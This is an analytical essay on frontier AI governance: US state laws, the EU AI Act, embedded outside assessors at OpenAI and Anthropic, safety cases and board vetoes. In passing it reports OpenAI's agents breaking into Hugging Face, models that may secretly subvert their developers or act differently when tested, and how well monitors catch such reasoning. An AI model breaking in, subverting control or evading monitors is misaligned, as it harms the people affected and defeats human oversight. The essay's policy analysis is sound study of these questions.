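Regulators can also check a bank's risk estimates by waiting, because defaults are common enough that a few years of data reveal whether the estimates were too low. The harms in AI developers' safety frameworks are supposed never to happen. If a developer says a release carries a 0.1% chance of catastrophe and nothing goes wrong, outsiders can't tell whether the true figure was 0.1% or 5%. Smaller incidents, like the break-in at Hugging Face, give some information, but they are too few and too varied to be used like a default rate. Aviation also learned from its failures, in which 346 people died, but an AI regulator would hope not to learn from the events that the frameworks describe.

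Random assignment weakens the tie between auditors and the plants they audit when there are hundreds of plants and many auditors. With a handful of AI developers and perhaps four qualified assessors, each assessor would soon be assigned to the same developer again, and so would have reason to stay on good terms with it even if assignments were random.

Outside reviews of AI models could adopt a central pool of money now, because it doesn't depend on measuring anything. A bonus for accuracy would be much harder to adopt, since whoever awarded it would have to know the right answer.

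## Do the new AI laws take approval out of developers' hands?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws on the severe risks that safety frameworks cover. In the three American states, a developer still writes its own deployment rules and decides whether a model meets them, but the state can fine the developer for breaking them. European officials can go further and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but the developer doesn't need their permission to release one.

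### California and New York: a duty to follow your own rules

California's AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn more than $500 million a year. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025).

The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company sets its capability thresholds, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it reviews its safeguards when deciding on a release. The legislature chose the topics, but the company decides how to address each one. A company could set its thresholds very high and still satisfy the law, as long as it described them accurately and kept to them.

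The legislature did set one part of the standard itself by defining catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. That threshold is far stricter than the one OpenAI had chosen for its Preparedness Framework.

Under SB 53, a company that breaks its own published framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek. The company is therefore not the only one who interprets its framework. OpenAI decided for itself what "halt" meant when it was developing Astra, but if a company used that word in its SB 53 framework, the Attorney General could dispute the company's reading in court.

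The Attorney General would first have to learn of the breach. Companies must report serious incidents within 15 days and give the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a violation, and their reports may be the most likely source of a case.

Even then, SB 53 does not let the Attorney General stop a release, though another law might. The fine is also small for companies of this size. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in about 26 minutes.

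A developer can avoid breaching its framework by amending it first. It has to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but it does not need an official to accept the justification. Eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its security standard and published the change and its reasons, which SB 53 would have allowed.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Its text (New York State Senate, 2026) follows California's law closely but is stricter in places. Companies must describe their approach "in detail" and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and they face penalties of up to $3 million for a repeat violation.

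New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement with this office. The statement mainly lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so the requirement is more like registration than a licence. A company that doesn't file owes $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid fees. The office can write rules to implement the law and may ask for more reporting, such as copies of the frameworks. The act doesn't clearly let the office set a capability threshold or reject a filing because a model is dangerous.

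### Illinois and the auditors

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires annual independent audits. California and New York don't require them, and Dougherty (2026) describes them as the first that any state has required. The act has the same ten-topic framework and the same fines as New York's law. The framework and the audits become compulsory on 1 January 2028.

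In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the findings. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the auditor still has a reason to please a client who decides whether to hire it again next year. Illinois doesn't require random assignment of auditors, payment from a central pool, repeat measurements or any of the other reforms that together made audits more accurate in Gujarat.

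The law does require more openness than Gujarat's old system seems to have had. Auditors must see unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the law, explain their methods, disclose their own conflicts of interest and sign the report. The company then has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions. The state's emergency management agency and Attorney General can ask for access, but under the law they also receive a redacted copy. Officials may therefore be unable to see the details they would need to judge whether an auditor had been too lenient.

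The auditor has to decide whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's section on frameworks and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether the thresholds are sensible, so a company that perfectly followed a weak framework could get a clean report.

California took a voluntary approach. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 requires a state agency to work out by 2028 how to designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven skill in assessing AI risks. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one, and Senator Jerry McNerney's office, which sponsored the bill, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework".

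Developers still have some reason to hire an auditor. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, a court can treat an audit under the state's standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence, so a good audit might help the developer defend itself.

An earlier version of SB 813 would have come closer to setting the standard. It would have created a state commission to publish minimum and advanced standards for assessing AI models, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis. In the final version, the agency writes criteria for the auditors, who propose their own tests and metrics when they apply. The agency must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This gives developers a say in how the state chooses their auditors, although they also have much of the knowledge the agency needs.

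### Europe: a veto after the fact

The European Union's AI Act sets companies' basic duties in law. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which by default include models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must assess and reduce that risk. They must also evaluate the models, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers companies one way to show that they are meeting these duties. Independent experts drafted it, with comments from companies, academics and campaign groups. A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to write a framework that divides each risk into tiers and explains what level of risk the company will accept. It sends this framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and normally sends a report on each model by the time of release. OpenAI,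 Anthropic and Google signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused to sign, but the AI Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs.

The developer still does most of the drafting and makes the first decision on release, but officials can overrule it. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself and require a company to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million in California.

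This power is a veto, and officials may use it too late. If the AI Office first sees the report on a model at about the time customers get the model, officials will probably still be reading the report when any early harm occurs. Withdrawing a model also can't retrieve copies people have already downloaded. But a company that knows officials could force an expensive recall has a reason to ask them about a doubtful case before release.

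The United States has no federal law of this kind. In the White House Accord of September 2026, leading AI companies agreed to maintain internal controls, hire an outside auditor and give a board committee responsibility for safety. The Accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It could still matter, because a board committee that takes its job seriously can delay a launch even if no law requires a delay.

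| | Who writes the deployment rules | Who approves a release | Who checks compliance | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The developer, on ten set topics | The developer | The Attorney General, using company reports and whistleblowers | Nobody under the act; fines up to $1 million |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The developer, on ten set topics | The developer | The Attorney General and a new state office | Nobody under the act; fines up to $1 million, then $3 million |
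| Illinois, SB 315 (framework and audits from 2028) | The developer, on ten set topics | The developer | An auditor that the developer hires, and the Attorney General | Nobody under the act; fines up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | No new rules for developers | The developer | State-approved or registered auditors, if a developer hires one | Nobody |
| European Union, AI Act and Code of Practice | The developer, within duties set by the Act | The developer | The AI Office | The Commission, which can restrict or withdraw a model |
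| White House Accord | The developer | The developer | An outside auditor and a board committee | Nobody outside the company |

### What happens to a promise when the state can enforce it

The state laws mostly hold companies to their own promises, which gives companies a reason to promise less. A law that set its own standard would require the same precautions of every developer, whatever it had promised.

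Suppose a developer is considering a promise not to release any model until an outside laboratory has finished a six-week test. The promise would bring it $3 million worth of goodwill from customers. There is a 20% chance that, when the time comes, waiting would cost it $50 million in sales. (The figures are invented, and they leave out the embarrassment of breaking a promise.)

If the fine for breaking the promise is $1 million, the developer makes the promise and then breaks it if waiting turns out to be expensive. If the fine is $100 million, the developer would keep the promise, but keeping it would cost $10 million on average, which is more than the goodwill is worth, so the developer never makes it. In this example, no fine of any size gets the developer to both make and keep the promise.

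If the goodwill were worth $12 million instead, any fine above $50 million would lead the developer to make the promise and keep it, coming out $2 million ahead on average. Legal enforcement can therefore make a promise believable when customers value it enough to cover its cost. It does much less for precautions that mainly protect people who aren't customers, and a safety framework is largely about protecting those people.

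A company can also limit its exposure by making vague promises, since it is hard to prove that it broke a commitment to act "as appropriate". Or it can put its more ambitious promises in a separate document. Anthropic separates its voluntary policy from the documents it writes to meet its legal duties, and OpenAI has its own framework for regulators. Both companies may simply have found it easier to answer lawmakers' questions this way, but the separation also lets them promise more in the voluntary text than in the one a state can enforce. It doesn't protect them completely, because all three states also penalise materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

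California's low fines reduce this problem, because a developer that promises a lot risks only a small penalty if it falls short. Low fines also give developers little reason to keep expensive promises. Higher fines would make promises more reliable, but developers would probably make fewer of them unless lawmakers also set a minimum standard for every framework.

Setting that minimum is hard because lawmakers would have to decide how much risk is too much, and they know less about the models than the developers do. A fixed test might also be out of date within a year. Companies can update their own rules as quickly as the technology changes, which is the strongest reason for leaving the drafting to them.

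### How New York's ban on dangerous releases disappeared

New York's legislature tried to set a standard for deployment in a bill it passed in June 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have banned a developer from deploying a model if doing so created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The developer would still have made the first judgement, but the Attorney General could have asked a court to overrule it and block the model. The final act omits both the ban and the power to seek a court order.

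| | Passed in June 2025 | Final version, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban; the developer must follow its own framework |
| Required safeguards | Must be appropriate to prevent unreasonable risk | The developer describes its own approach |
| Severe harm | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident |
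| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Court order | The Attorney General can ask for one | No such provision |
| Records of safety tests | Detailed enough for others to repeat the tests | Published summaries of the results |
| Theft of a model's weights | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable if it leads to death or injury |
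| Internal use | No regular reports | Regular risk summaries to the state |

Some changes strengthened the bill. The final version covers smaller disasters, creates an office to run the law and requires companies to report on models they use internally. But it also lets the developer decide how much risk is acceptable. Under the June text, a court would have decided that in a disputed case.

The change to incident reporting could matter soon. The June version covered a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested, if this clearly showed an increased risk of critical harm. It would probably have covered the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, in which nobody was physically hurt. Under the final version, an incident without injuries or catastrophic damage counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls and this materially raised the risk of catastrophe.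 A company could reasonably argue that a similar break-in didn't qualify.

Developers and investors had lobbied hard over the RAISE Act. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Alphabet and Meta had concentrated their New York lobbying spending on bills like it. Two trade groups, NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, asked Hochul to veto the bill, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. A political fund called Leading the Future ran a three-month campaign about the bill and donated to Hochul's re-election. The fund has more than $100 million, according to San Francisco Public Press, and its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

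In December 2025 Hochul proposed replacing the whole bill with California's text, nearly verbatim according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). The American Prospect noted that the changes brought the bill closer to what industry groups had asked for, and that two of its critics, the investor Ron Conway and the trade association Tech:NYC, had recently held fundraisers for her. Legislators then won back a few additions, and the maximum fine for repeat violations rose from $1 million in her draft to $3 million.

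Alex Bores, the assemblyman who sponsored the bill, blamed pressure from large technology companies for the rewrite, according to Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure after NY Gov Hochul severely scales back AI safety legislation*. Hochul instead objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had a point, because companies wouldn't have known what counted as an unreasonable risk until a court ruled on it. But she removed that standard instead of making it more specific, and the final law contains no test of how safe a model has to be.

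Copying California also had a practical advantage. Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the result because companies would face fewer conflicting state laws, and a governor could want that without being swayed by donations. The text moved towards what the industry wanted after the industry lobbied, but this sequence does not show how much of the change the lobbying caused.

In this episode Hochul was close to being a proposer-approver, since she drafted the replacement and could veto the original. Some of the lobbying groups wanted no law at all, so she didn't go further than they wanted, although Epstein and Nitzan's theorem would predict that a politician who profits from a fight would do so. The agenda-setter model fits better. A veto would have left New York with no law, which was a bad fallback for the legislators, so they had reason to accept much less than they had passed. But a veto seemed unlikely,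 which may be why they could still bargain for additions.

The RAISE Act lost its section on employee protections before the final negotiations, between its introduction in March 2025 and its passage by the legislature in June. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that earlier drafts also required outside audits.

### Developers that support the laws that bind them

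Experts had described these methods of influence before any of the state laws passed. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies might capture regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions policymakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned the influence of company money on academic research, and nine mentioned the control of information. Seven mentioned the industry's prestige, and seven mentioned its influence on the media. These counts don't measure how often companies used each method or whether it worked.

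The state laws may contain an example of agenda-setting. The opening findings of California's SB 53 credit major developers with making published frameworks "an industry best practice", and the law then makes that practice compulsory. New York repeated the finding almost word for word, and Illinois built on both laws. Companies had shaped the solution before anyone lobbied over the wording. That isn't necessarily sinister, since lawmakers often start from what careful companies already do, and California Legislature records list three advocacy groups, not developers, as the sponsors of SB 53.

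Copying also spreads the effects of lobbying. City & State New York (2025) reported that California had changed SB 53 significantly at developers' request before it passed. New York inherited those concessions when Hochul adopted the text. In Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*, a source said that a law meant as a floor would "suddenly become the ceiling".

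Illinois went above that level with SB 315. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the bill, according to ChatAI's *Illinois Could Become First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits*. Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, said it would formalise several things leading developers already did voluntarily.

A sceptic would say that this is why they supported it. A law that mostly requires what a company already does adds little to its costs and burdens rivals that do less. It may also prevent stricter rules. SB 315 reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state, so a city like Chicago can't add its own rules, and SB 53 similarly overrides local rules in California. Brockman also helped fund the campaign over New York's bill some months before OpenAI endorsed the one in Illinois, which adds to the suspicion. But that was a personal donation, and OpenAI may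 simply have thought the Illinois bill was better.

The developers' support could also be sincere. If competition pushes a company to loosen its rules, the company should welcome a law that binds its rivals equally. The audits are also a risk for the companies, since an auditor might find that they broke their own frameworks and they would have to publish the finding. SB 315 requires frameworks and audits only from companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Smaller companies that train frontier models have lighter duties, such as publishing basic information about each new model, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers, so the law would probably do little to keep start-ups out of the market.

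Their support for SB 315 fits both explanations, because the law leaves the release decision with them. Anthropic has gone further by recommending that third parties eventually judge whether a developer's safety case is good enough, but this places no burden on the company until a legislature takes it up. The two companies' response to a bill with the release ban from New York's June 2025 text would be better evidence of what they want.

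## Which checks around a developer separate drafting from approval in practice?

American law leaves the release decision with the developer, so in the United States any separation has to come from checks that developers accept voluntarily. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with the kind of access an employee has. How much such an evaluator can do depends on the terms, and six questions bring out most of the differences:

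1. Who appoints the checker?
2. Who pays?
3. What may the checker see?
4. Whom may the checker talk to?
5. What may the checker publish?
6. Can the checker stop a release?

The first five powers determine whether a checker can find out what is going on and tell anyone. Only the last concerns approval, so a developer could show an outsider every document it has and still decide on its own releases. None of the powers covers drafting, so even a checker with all of them might have to apply whatever rule the developer had just written.

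### The terms of OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations that will work inside the company. Apollo Research will look for signs that models secretly work against their developers. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review the tests OpenAI uses to catch deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models, will help monitor and debug training.

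OpenAI chose all four. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one set of terms in detail. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Some screening is unavoidable when outsiders handle unreleased models. But OpenAI could also use this power to keep out known critics, which gives assessors who hope to be invited back a reason not to criticize it.

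Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs, equipment and workspace. Goodfire's position is more awkward because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which makes it more like a supplier than an inspector. Its role is compared to contract work by thezvi, who also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence.

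The assessors' access also varies. Transluce has six weeks from early December with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read their raw chains of thought. OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access Transluce requests, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. METR sets its own priorities, but only within one training run and under agreed limits. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote, quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), that METR's assessment is "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed.

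Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They can talk freely only to staff OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), so an employee who wanted to raise a concern discreetly would probably not go to Apollo.

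Apollo may not publish what employees say unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it, a step the agreement calls attestation. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that someone switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo can report this if it finds the gap in the records. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions, but can't repeat what the engineer said. The rule has a reasonable purpose, since an engineer may misremember. But when OpenAI declines, a reader would learn only that something was missing, and couldn't tell whether it was trivial.

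OpenAI can't have findings redacted merely because they are unfavourable, but it can ask Apollo to remove the confidential evidence behind them. Apollo may then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce has a similar right, except that it can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may include the models that matter most. For example, it couldn't publish what it found in a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI has held back.

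None of the four can stop a release, and thezvi points out that none is checking whether OpenAI keeps to its own safety commitments. An assessor who isn't checking compliance can't dispute OpenAI's reading of a word like "halt". OpenAI has been fairly open about this division of labour. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm its safety claims or add evidence to them, which leaves the decision with OpenAI.

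Transluce has one indirect route to a veto. It will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can delay a release, and it can also take disputes about access to the committee. A problem that the public never hears about could therefore still reach people who can act on it, without passing through the executives who want to launch. OpenAI and Transluce plan a follow-on assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which might help more because it would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

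### The promise of employee-level access

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, who she said help an outside researcher find blind spots. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work.

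OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Its head of frontier assurance, Lama Ahmad, said the assessors would have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that OpenAI's researchers use.

The lack of a standard may explain why the terms differ between assessors, but not why they fall short of a promise that OpenAI's chief executive worded. Transluce, which has no obvious reason to play down its own project, says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

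Some of the harshest critics are former insiders. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a longer copy of NPR's story, quotes him calling the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wants to walk back quietly. OpenAI had dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, ostensibly over how they shared information in an outside safety collaboration. The three may well hold a grudge, but they also saw the arrangements from the inside. thezvi notes that the dismissals, justified or not, could make other employees more careful about what they tell an assessor.

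Seven weeks before its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo Research (2026) argued for access equivalent to an employee's in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*. It explained that testing a finished model shortly before release misses dangers that arise while the company is using the model internally. Such testing also reveals little about the company's monitoring or how staff respond to warnings, and the model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Apollo then accepted less access than it had called for. An assessor who turns down a poor offer may end up with nothing, like the voters in the school budget example, so the developer can offer terms only slightly better than no access.

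Time matters as much as access. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site, according to Mother Jones, or at most 18 working days between them. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as significantly less reliable than human researchers. Apollo's review has a narrower scope, but its team of six will have far more time, with about 24 months of work between them.

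### Outside reviewers at Anthropic

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators first, but by the start of December it did not appear to have named any. METR's work on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, the company's best-known outside study, doesn't count towards the commitment. In the statement carried by ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said this work had begun well before the commitment and was separate from it.

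The study still gives an idea of what Anthropic will allow. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks on the study and interviewed roughly 15 employees. METR reviewed staff surveys, staffing figures, computing use and the performance of unreleased models, but didn't have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems. McCandlish says METR had complete independence to form its conclusions.

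METR had much less freedom to show how it reached its conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to say this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The missing evidence matters because the answer depends heavily on method. Lorica notes that METR's estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. Without the redacted evidence, an outsider who would have chosen a different method can't rerun the analysis.

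Anthropic's policy has a separate procedure for outside review of its Risk Reports, which the company strengthened in version 3.2 on 29 April 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now ask for an outside review, Anthropic needs the Trust's approval of the reviewers it selects, and the company must brief the Trust regularly. Anthropic still chooses the candidates, so the Trust can reject a reviewer it considers too friendly but can't appoint the one it prefers. If the Trust kept refusing, Anthropic would presumably have to offer someone more independent.

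Anthropic's executives normally approve a Risk Report before the Trust sees it, so a review that the Trust then requests can only comment on a decision they have already made. But if the decision relies heavily on marginal risk, the Trust must also approve the report, and it could refuse until it had seen an outside review. Combining the power to request a review with the power to withhold approval would give an outside reviewer real influence over a release. If Anthropic extended the Trust's right of consent to every Risk Report on its most capable models, this would be the normal procedure.

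### Have outside reviews changed any decisions?

METR published its review of Anthropic's August Risk Report on 5 November. The review assessed the models Anthropic had on 15 July, almost four months earlier. Anthropic had released newer models in the meantime, so the review could no longer affect the decisions it examined.

METR's findings may have affected a later decision by Anthropic. Ajeya Cotra of METR, in a comment thezvi quotes, concluded from her colleagues' findings and Anthropic's policy that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for automated research. Anthropic declared the threshold met five days after METR published. But on the day of publication, McCandlish had already said that Anthropic would report in the coming weeks on where it stood against its policy. Anthropic might have made the declaration anyway, or METR might have influenced it in private discussions before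 publishing. There seems to be no public case of an outside review stopping or delaying a release at either company.

Some reviews aren't meant to separate drafting from approval. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers shared their most capable internal models and private information about how they monitor them. METR wrote a confidential report for each developer, then a public one after the developers had approved which non-public information it could disclose. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals rather than before each launch. That suits dangers inside the company, which can arise before a release, but no particular decision depends on the result.

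### Who accepts a safety case?

Reviewing a developer's decision is easier when the developer has to spell out its reasoning. One way to do this is a safety case, a written, structured argument that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each step. OpenAI calls safety cases for large training runs an "aspirational north star" and says rigorous arguments will be harder to make for AI models than for aircraft or nuclear plants, because new kinds of complexity emerge as the models improve.

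In its assignment at OpenAI, Apollo will assess four claims that form such an argument: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers' control, that strong tests don't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. The third claim depends on the fourth. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is attempting subversion. If the monitors have a 90% chance of catching it, seeing nothing lowers the chance of subversion to about 1%. If they have only a 20% chance of catching it, seeing nothing lowers the chance to only about 8%. A safety case makes this dependence explicit, so a reviewer who finds a flaw in the monitoring also knows that seeing no attempts is much weaker evidence that there were none.

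Writing a safety case does not by itself separate drafting from approval. In the nuclear industry, the operator typically writes the safety case and a regulator decides whether to accept it. As long as executives at Anthropic and OpenAI make that decision themselves, a safety case mainly gives them a better-organised version of what they already read. It would still make outside criticism more precise, because a critic could reject one claim and show which other claims depend on it.

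The main danger is that authors who know which conclusion they need will look for evidence to support it. A good reviewer would try to refute the case, as some of Anthropic's internal critics and Apollo's testers are supposed to do. This takes skilled people, and it is worth their time only if someone with the authority to reject the case will read their findings.

### Thresholds shared between developers

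On 30 November OpenAI proposed limits that go beyond its own rules. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argues that developers should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each one. The limits could rise as safeguards and human abilities improved. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to an essay from the week before by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and reports that the first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

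OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, with lower scores being better. A model that always gives the correct next piece a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. The score also depends on how the model divides text into pieces. Suppose two models give a passage the same overall probability, but one splits it into 100 pieces and the other into 150. If the first has a perplexity of 10, the second has one of about 4.6, even though they predict the passage equally well.

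According to TechCrunch's reporting, relayed by the Greek outlet InfoCom (2026), Pachocki acknowledges that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore stay under a threshold while its models became much more capable. OpenAI has published its models' scores over time, but they come from its internal code and outsiders can't verify them. OpenAI proposes combining perplexity with other tests, which would help if the developers could agree on them.

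If developers shared a threshold, no single developer would draft it. Anthropic couldn't redefine it two weeks before a launch, and OpenAI wouldn't need an exception for careless rivals if they had to follow the same rule. OpenAI cites the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards. But the companies that the rule restricts would still draft it. A company that would be content with no agreement could also hold out for a lax one, because the others need an agreement more than it does.

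OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play, so the proposal doesn't yet settle who would approve crossing one. In an early essay on planning for artificial general intelligence, the company had already endorsed independent audits before release and public standards for when a developer should stop a training run or may release a model.

### Giving the board a veto

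Both companies could strengthen bodies they already have. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can delay a release "until safety concerns are resolved" (OpenAI, 2025), but a release goes ahead if the committee does nothing. If a release required the committee's consent, an executive who withheld information from the committee would only delay the launch.

Requiring the committee's consent delays releases more than giving it a veto. Suppose a developer releases ten models a year, and a fully informed committee would reject one of them. If the committee learns of the problem in time in only half of cases, a veto stops one bad release every two years. A consent rule could stop one every year, but if each release has to wait a week for the committee, each additional bad release stopped requires 20 weeks of delay, spread over 20 releases. That delay is easy to justify if the bad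 release could cause a disaster, but hard to justify if it would only have embarrassed the company. It makes sense to require consent only for the most capable models, provided that the executives don't decide which models those are.

Directors also have other jobs and may know little about machine learning. They could hire their own technical staff and question assessors without executives in the room. These steps wouldn't help much if the executives could have uncooperative directors replaced.

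### Paying reviewers from a common pool

Reviewers would have less reason to please a developer if it neither chose nor paid them. Every large developer could contribute a fixed amount to a common pool, and an independent body would assign reviewers and pay their fees, as in the Gujarat trial. Cost is unlikely to prevent this. Thirty reviewers at $500,000 each would cost $15 million a year, or $3 million for each of five developers, which is 0.015% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue.

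Qualified experts are harder to find than money. Few people outside the companies that build frontier models can judge one, and many of those who can will want to work for such a company later. Rotating reviewers between rival developers also risks leaks, because a reviewer who has seen one developer's training methods can't forget them when reviewing the next. Cooling-off periods, which OpenAI's protocols for its assessors already cover, reduce that risk but leave even fewer experts available.

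According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers described a technical arrangement in which outsiders evaluated a model without letting Google see the test questions. This stops a developer from training for the test, but it doesn't help a reviewer who needs to read internal messages or training records. A pool would therefore also need a rule on access that no single developer could rewrite.

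Developers could also capture the body that runs the pool, especially if they supply its board members as well as its money. Fixed, compulsory contributions would prevent a developer from threatening to stop paying. Agreeing on what a review should achieve would also help. AVERI, an auditing organisation founded in January 2026 by Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, has proposed, with 47 co-authors, four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. A common scale would let readers distinguish a brief review from a thorough one, whoever paid for it.

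### Slowing down amendments

A developer that can loosen its rules with immediate effect doesn't need to persuade any approver. It could limit this power by publishing every amendment a fixed time before relying on it. With a 30-day delay, Anthropic's narrower security standard of 14 May 2025 would have applied from 13 June, and Claude Opus 4, released on 22 May, would have had to meet the broader one. If Anthropic's security already met the broader standard, the delay would not have held up the release, and the public would have learned that the standard was met. Otherwise, Anthropic would have had to postpone the release or admit that it was making an exception.

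The length of the delay matters because Anthropic revised its weapons threshold exactly 14 days before it launched Claude Mythos 5, so a two-week delay would have expired on launch day. A longer delay keeps a badly written rule in force for longer, which is a drawback in a field that changes every few months. Stricter rules could take effect at once, as OpenAI's new monitoring rule did after the Hugging Face attack, but companies may disagree with outsiders about which changes are stricter. Anthropic, for example, called its revision of the weapons threshold a clarification. The delay should therefore apply to any change in the delay itself, and to every other change unless somebody outside the company confirms that it tightens the rule.

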